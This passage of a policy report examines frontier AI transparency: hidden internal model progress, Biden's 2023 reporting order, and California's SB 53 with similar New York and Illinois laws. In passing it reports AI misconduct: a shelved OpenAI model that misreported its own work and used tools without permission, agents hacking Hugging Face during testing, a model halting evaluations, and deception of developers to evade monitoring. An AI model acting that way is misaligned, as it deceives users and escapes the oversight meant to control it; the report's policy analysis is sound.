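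The change came nine months before outsiders saw the numbers. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model with a lower loss than any public one. METR left that model out of its calculation, so the sevenfold figure does not depend on it.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. A company can evidently release commercially sensitive data when it sees a reason to. Within two weeks, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that, outsiders can't tell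 how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

The sevenfold figure may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI itself described the test sample as small, and that the company changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

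Loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. AI progress was therefore not slow in the years that look slow on the chart, and a sevenfold change in loss does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Two indexes based on what models can do show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on December 5 METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

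### The model OpenAI did not release

Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* published Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), which reported that OpenAI had dropped the model it planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision that day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

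Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Both faults are more serious because Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult work without help.

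OpenAI made a cautious decision here, and a senior employee explained it on the record. But someone who followed just the company's releases would have seen only a gap in the version numbers when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so the public record of safety tests is skewed towards models that passed. If a company tested ten models, shelved three and published cards for the other seven, a reader would find no failures.

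The news coverage gave the direction of two test results. A regulator would want the scores and the test dates to judge how serious the results were. It would also want to know whether employees kept using the model, since a company can decide not to sell a model and still run it internally.

### What a delay hides

METR's time horizons offer a way to gauge the size of these delays. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR estimated that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours.

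If outsiders see a model *d* months late, the horizon inside the company will have grown by a factor of 2^(*d*/3.6) by then. The first row below uses the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos and its announcement.

| Delay | Growth the delay hides | Horizon inside when the public sees 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
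| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |

At eight hours a day, 27 hours is between three and four days of work, and 86 hours is more than two working weeks. With a six-month delay, an official who used public models to plan for AI that could handle half a week's work would already face AI that could handle two weeks' work.

The calculation assumes that the trend METR measured on public models also holds for unreleased ones, which may not be true. A company could have no model better than its latest release, or it could have made a sudden advance that the trend doesn't reflect.

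### What outsiders can work out for themselves

Delays are sometimes much shorter than this. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, on October 16, 2026, and the company published the result before the end of the month. But a mathematical discovery is good publicity, so a developer has more reason to publish it quickly than to publish a failed safety test.

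Outsiders can also learn a lot about the pace of progress from public models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into a single score for each model. OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025 and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026, a rise of roughly one point a month that anyone can extrapolate. Epoch AI also tested whether progress had accelerated. It prepared the data in four ways, including one that keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster improvement, and its main conclusions held in all four.

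Some of the apparent surprises were visible in public data. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts, points out that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 shows up in Epoch's ordinary scores. OpenAI had gone through a similar change a year earlier, when it introduced reasoning models. The blogger suspects that Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

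gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes a similar case about OpenAI's loss record. Observers already knew that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described a model of around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. A sharp improvement at about that time is what one would expect. This is a plausible explanation, and gw does not claim to have proved it, but it came after OpenAI had published the chart. It is much easier to see that the public clues pointed to a jump once somebody has shown how big the jump was.

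Public scores also show the rate of progress better than they show the current level. If every model reaches the public three months late, the trend line has the right slope but sits three months behind. If companies start holding back their best models for longer, the line flattens, and progress appears to slow even when it has not.

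## The 2023 US order for confidential reports to government

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. One part required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the Department of Commerce, starting while they were still planning the training. This is officials-only disclosure, in which the government receives information and withholds it from the public. With such disclosure, officials could in principle learn about a model like Claude Mythos months before anyone had used it. President Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

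### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers had to report any training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from interference, who held each model's weights and how they guarded those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack or probe a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done about the problems. The government cared most about tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. But the reporting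 duty did not require companies to run any of these tests.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Commerce would therefore have known about any single site in the country that could train a covered model in a month.

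The reporting duty applied whether or not a company ever released its model. Compute works well as a trigger for advance reports because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Center for Data Innovation objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that a model can use less compute than another and still be more dangerous, and it wanted thresholds based on performance.

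The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, agreed that compute was an imperfect measure but knew of no better one. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. A fixed threshold would still catch the frontier developers, which keep using more compute, but it would miss companies that reached the same capabilities a few years later.

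### A law from the Korean War

Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the president could direct industry for the Korean War. Section 705 of the act allows the president to demand information from companies, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024).

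Several prominent Republicans called the order unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that Biden was using an emergency power in peacetime for something other than defence production. Bullock, a lawyer, considered this complaint politically reasonable but legally weak. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, and nothing in the act forbids a survey with no end date.

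The defence basis affected how BIS justified its questions. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS argued that military equipment would increasingly depend on these models, so officials needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an adversary could do with them. It also wanted to know whether the government should stimulate their development. A developer's report on a dangerous new capability could therefore have given the government a reason to help develop that capability further. OpenAI asked BIS to limit its own use of the information.

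### The 2024 survey and the plan for quarterly reports

BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced at Stanford University that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it". She did not explain what the government might do afterward, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*.

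In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot for the rule.

| What the company does | When |
|---|---|
| Emails BIS a notice of any covered training run or cluster, current or planned for the next six months | January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 |
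| Answers the questions BIS sends back | Within 30 days |
| Completes an answer that BIS finds incomplete | Within 14 days |
| Answers requests for clarification | Within 7 days |

BIS could ask about anything relevant to safety or national security. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, calculated that this was 333 hours for each of 15 companies and called it a vast underestimate. Even ten times as many hours would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company.

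The timetable had a more serious weakness. If the rule had been in force in early 2026 and the training of Mythos had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have reported the training run by January 15. Its staff began using the model on February 24, and the next notice would have been due on April 15, eight days after the company announced the model publicly. BIS would have known that a large model was in development and could have asked about its hacking abilities. But unless BIS happened to ask at the right time, Anthropic could have complied in full without reporting those abilities before the announcement.

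A company that discovered something just after sending one notice could wait three months for the next and then take 30 days to answer questions. At the rate METR estimated in November 2026, the length of task that AI can handle would more than double in those four months. CCIA wanted reports at most twice a year and 60 days for answers. That could stretch the delay to eight months, in which task length would grow nearly fivefold at the same rate.

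MIRI proposed that companies also report important unplanned developments promptly, for example within one business week. This would remove the temptation to start a risky training run just after filing a report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* made a similar proposal and suggested letting employees and outside parties report to BIS too.

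METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the rule but identified drafting mistakes. BIS had left the order's list of dangerous capabilities out of the binding text. BIS also referred to measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, although a better score on a test of bioweapons knowledge means a more dangerous model.

### Revocation, and what is known about the reports

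Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. A second order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American "AI dominance". BIS had not finalised its proposed rule, and it is unclear whether the bureau ever formally withdrew it.

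Some companies reported while the order was in force. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) mentions that developers had notified the department of red-team results, training plans and large clusters. It does not name the companies, count them or describe anything they reported. A month earlier, BIS had estimated that the compute threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so many of the reports may have concerned models that companies were still planning.

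There is no public record of whether officials checked the reports, shared them with other agencies or changed any decision because of them, or of what happened to the reports after the revocation. Section 705 partly explains this, since it forbids the government from publishing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. But the government could have published the number of companies that reported without revealing any secrets, and earlier surveys of other industries had led to long written assessments.

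The order showed that the government could make frontier developers report quickly, but it provides almost no evidence on whether confidential reports help officials prepare.

### The foresight gap

The reasoning behind such reports predates the order. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for the research group GovAI in 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the British government had a "foresight gap": it could not see advances in AI coming, so it made policy in a panic after each one, as it had after the launch of ChatGPT. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which developers would send the government a "training run report" covering test results and compute, and update it as the work went on. Ideally, officials would be told at least a month before training began and again a month before release.

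Three leading laboratories had just promised the UK early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone did not think access could replace reports. A company may run tests that the government lacks the skill to run, and the government cannot learn some facts about a model, such as how much compute went into it, by using it. A report can also describe a model that the company has yet to train, when there is nothing to access. In their plan, a policy manager and two technical experts would study the reports and send advice to regulators, standards bodies and national security planners.

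An agency that received a confidential warning could ask hospitals to fix their software sooner without telling them why. A public announcement would alert attackers at the same time as everyone else.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed who should receive each kind of information from AI developers. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, so they had reason to take commercial secrecy seriously. Only government would learn how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Reports on test results, safeguards, accidents and near misses would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that submitted reports of their own. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave well is a safeguard, but it may also be the reason customers buy the product.

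They also say that a government body receiving reports should be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, and act on it, and that it should do so impartially. Commerce only partly met these conditions. Its new AI Safety Institute was still hiring technical staff, and the order's reporting section gave the department no power to delay a model, whatever a report revealed.

### Leaks and theft

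An office that collects reports from every frontier developer is an attractive target for spies, who could learn about several companies from one break-in. BIS planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. In 2023, hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of senior US officials, including Raimondo. METR wanted end-to-end encryption and strict limits on who could open the reports. CCIA asked BIS to provide a safer way to submit reports and to collect no more than it needed.

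MIRI suggested three tiers of access. The most protected tier would hold secrets about algorithms, the location of model weights and details of companies' security. The middle tier, for chosen agencies and trusted partners, would hold results of dangerous-capability tests, and the lowest would hold harmless general information. MIRI added that the sensitivity of the data should not become an excuse for weak reporting.

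Tiered access limits how much one stolen password can expose, but spies still want the top tier most. MIRI's list of suggested questions included recent security breaches and the departures of employees who had access to secrets, and the answers would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Officials could inspect such material at the company instead of collecting it. A notice saying only that a large training run will start in March helps officials plan and is much less useful to a thief.

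The companies are targets whether or not they file reports. CSET considers the weights of the most advanced American models vulnerable to theft by China, and stolen weights would let a thief run the model, while a stolen report would only reveal information about it. The added risk from a well-designed report therefore looks acceptable, though sending one by ordinary email would be hard to defend.

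### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies also worry about what officials might disclose deliberately. Section 705 already protected their answers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA wanted BIS to state that the reports were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government records. Legal confidentiality protects documents better than it protects what officials remember, and an official who reads one company's training plans may later work for a competitor. Borrowing experts from outside government, as Mulani and Whittlestone suggested, would make this risk harder to control.

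None of the leading laboratories that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports every six months, secure handling and more time to answer, and OpenAI wanted standard questions limited to national security. The laboratories may have found mandatory reporting easy to accept because the rule only required them to answer questions.

A developer may have more to fear from its own test results, because if it reports that a model is dangerous and then releases it, anyone the model harms will want to use that report in court. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to report results could discourage rigorous testing, the same problem that Polinsky and Shavell found for product risks in general. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. A broad safe harbour would let a company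 avoid liability for harm by reporting the danger beforehand. A narrower one could keep the report out of court while leaving the company liable for the harm.

### Can the public judge what officials do?

Reporting only to officials leaves the public as uninformed as before. Voters can't tell whether officials read a report, misunderstood it or ignored it. Officials could also abuse what they learn, and this danger grows when they can review models in secret, as in the 2026 US framework. Kolt and colleagues would give independent experts some of the information and a role in advising government. This would improve the advice, but the public would have to trust the experts as well.

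Bank supervision has dealt with the same problem for decades. American examiners review a bank's loans and records and rate the bank from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The bank learns its rating but may not publish it, because news of a bad one could start a run. Instead, the public gets standard financial statements from banks every quarter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number of "problem banks" and their combined assets without naming them. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough, the law requires an inspector general to investigate and report.

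Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows that a regulator can have confidential information about a company's problems and still fail to act on it in time. Federal Reserve examiners had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, but supervisors were too slow to make it fix them. The public learned this because the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision seven weeks after the failure, along with documents that would normally have stayed secret.

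Bank examiners also inspect records themselves, while BIS proposed to rely on written answers even though section 705 allowed inspections. Bank regulators can restrict what a weak bank does, and BIS had no comparable power.

Delayed publication would be easier to copy. A developer could publish a hash of each confidential report on the day of filing, as Anthropic did for unfixed software flaws, and release the report itself a year or two later. The hash would prove that the text had not changed. Most training plans would be out of date by then, and the government could keep withholding the few details that would still help someone build a weapon. Some numbers could be published immediately. In 2024, the Commerce Department could have announced how many companies had reported and how often their answers had led officials to ask for more.

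## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

While the federal government was abandoning its reporting rule, California was working on the first US law to make frontier developers publish safety information. The state legislature had passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and fined repeat offenders up to 30% of a model's computing cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice, which they published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A month later Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding another bill, SB 53, to follow the experts' recommendations.

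Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is much weaker than the vetoed bill. An Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies had lobbied to weaken it further.

### Whom the law covers

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot get under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

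Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test exempts small companies, but also any laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has no product to sell. Such a laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about its internal models, however capable they were. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one leaves gaps. California's legislators knowingly accepted a gap, stating in the law that smaller companies' models might become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

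SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, many small, separate frauds would not count, even if together they cost more than $1 billion.

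### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself, but the law requires it to follow the framework it publishes.

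The company can still change the promise, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a safeguard on March 1 and not tell the public until March 31. A company that promises little is also less likely to break a promise, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information in a system card.

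SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026. Even if Mythos crossed the compute threshold, internal use did not require a transparency report. It is less clear whether the law required one in the following weeks, when outside security partners had the model. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party is deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic did not have to publish a report before its April 7 announcement if the partners were mainly testing Mythos, but it arguably had to publish one when they got access if they were mainly repairing their own software.

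Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then check whether a redaction was justified.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes safety claims somewhat more credible, since a developer that calls a dangerous model safe now risks a penalty. But someone has to discover the falsehood first, and people can rarely do that by reading a system card.

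### Confidential reports and critical safety incidents

Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set and communicate in writing. Unlike Biden's order, SB 53 does not require developers to report planned training. The office may therefore not learn of a model until the developer's staff have been using it for weeks or months.

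All frontier developers, including small ones, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
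- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if it has caused no harm. If spies copied the weights of the world's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under these definitions to report it. The definitions also don't clearly cover the occasion when Mythos stopped everyone's evaluations. What the definitions cover became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

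An incident report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incident information. These reports may contain little detail, because there are so few frontier developers that even a brief description could identify the company.

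### Whistleblowers and penalties

Companies write all of these documents themselves, so the law also protects some employees who know that the documents are wrong. A frontier developer may not prevent covered employees from disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, or punish them for doing so. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and, as Kwon and Casper describe, give monthly updates on any investigation.

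SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed it to this group and weakened other safeguards that critics wanted, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A product engineer who happens to discover a dangerous capability may not qualify, and SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to a journalist.

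The penalties are small too. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for most violations of SB 53, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the penalty for violating the whistleblower rules is only $10,000. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in under an hour and $10,000 in about half a minute. Employees who win in court can recover their lawyers' fees, which makes it easier to sue but does little more to deter a company of that size.

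California's older whistleblower law partly addresses the complaint about who qualifies, because it already protected employees in general when they reported violations of the law to the government. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so a product engineer who reports such a breach should be able to rely on the older protection. The new protection also covers reports of dangers that break no law, which were the main concern in the open letter from AI company employees that CSET cited. Employees outside safety roles who see such dangers are still exposed, and there could be many of them at a company where most engineers work with frontier models every day.

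### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The original bill differed markedly from SB 53, but the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the two laws "neatly into alignment", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The act requires an independent third party to audit each covered developer's compliance every year, which neither of the other states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI* reported that developers would have 72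 hours to notify the state's emergency agency and attorney general of a critical safety incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits: January 1, 2028) |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement and fee |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
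| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower terms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws require expedited notice when lives are at imminent risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers sell their models in every state. This is true for released models but less certain for internal ones. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a developer might avoid the Act by running an internal model outside the state.

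The Illinois audits should show whether companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but not necessarily whether those promises are any good. Developers also hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that Dranove and Jin describe for bond-rating agencies.

### The case for public disclosure

In October 2024, soon after the fight over SB 1047, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball wrote a joint essay for *TIME*, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AI could soon become catastrophically dangerous, had supported the bill. Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, had been one of its best-known critics.

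They agreed that the public should not have to rely on companies' goodwill to learn about frontier AI development. They wanted developers to announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, even in an unreleased model, and to publish the goals and rules they train models to follow. They also wanted developers to publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and the law to protect employees who raise concerns.

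People can support disclosure without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Those who fear disaster get an earlier warning, while those who think the fears are overblown get evidence that could prevent an unnecessary law.

SB 53 includes a version of their proposals on safety assessments and whistleblowers. It leaves out the proposal that would have mattered most for Mythos, a duty to announce major new capabilities when the company first sees them. Under that duty, defenders and attackers could both have learned of the model's hacking ability weeks earlier.

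*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called its approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Making companies disclose what they know produces evidence for later decisions. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so legislators trust them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

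Bailey (2026) reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* adds that annual, quarterly and incident reports give regulators continuing information instead of a single check.

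Publication also lets people compare companies. Before SB 53, a developer could publish a thorough system card for one model and almost nothing for the next. California's legislators found voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient. A common minimum at least makes an omission easier to notice.

Verification is the weak part of SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 gets companies to disclose what they intend to do, while managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. The criticism is fair, because an expert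 who reads a framework can spot a weak promise but can't tell from the framework whether the company kept it.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises the small steps California has since taken towards auditing. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may hire, and a court can consider such an audit if somebody later sues over harm. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

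### The circularity problem

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator must show that a law applies before it can demand the facts needed to show this. The problem is most serious for internal models.

Suppose a large company quietly trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. The company must publish a framework and send California confidential summaries, but it does neither. Outsiders have no product to test, and there are no customers to complain. California also has no register of developers, so there would be no missing registration to draw attention to the company.

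Kwon and Casper find the same problem in a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would have no effect on a model kept inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break such a law for years unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model.

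The problem is partly practical and partly legal. California's attorney general has general powers to subpoena companies in an investigation without first proving a violation, which eases the legal difficulty. But the attorney general still needs a reason to look at one company rather than another. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Google, which are known to train frontier models, but it matters much more for a little-known newcomer or a secret model inside a well-known company.

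New York's registration rule addresses the first of those cases. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and failing to file is itself a violation. But the register lists companies, not their internal models, and a company that has decided to hide a training run might not register.

Kwon and Casper also criticise the word "extensively". A framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff who use a model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on the model's work. Anthropic could therefore defend several dates as the start of its extensive use of Mythos.

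The duty to send summaries to the state does not depend on that word, which limits the damage. But the duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that sees no need for an assessment has nothing to summarise. Kwon and Casper suggest that obligations could instead depend on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would find that hard to check from outside. A limit on the total compute a model uses after training would be easier to check but a cruder measure of risk.

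Kwon and Casper complain that officials cannot verify summaries, which is a problem even when the summaries are honest. A truthful summary of Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos would have reassured officials. They would also have needed to see the list of checks to notice how little those checks established.

### The first year

A year after SB 53 became law, the companies' frameworks and system cards are public. Their incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, and the state's first annual report is not due until 2027. Outsiders cannot count the reported incidents or find out whether any company missed a deadline, so hardly anyone can judge how well the confidential reporting works.

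Ziosi and colleagues describe a law whose basic design is still taking shape. California faces choices such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs stronger evaluators and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

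The team was well placed to judge but not entirely independent. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify". Another member has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a third has joined Anthropic. Ball, who advised the team, now works at OpenAI.

It is also unclear how much the law has changed companies' behaviour. Leading developers published frameworks and system cards before they had to, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. Under SB 53 a developer can still do so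 if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

The officials who receive the reports may not be able to do much with them. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. Both need specialists who can judge a report about a frontier model. Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he proposed adding emergency shutdown powers and mandatory outside oversight.

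### Does the law compel speech?

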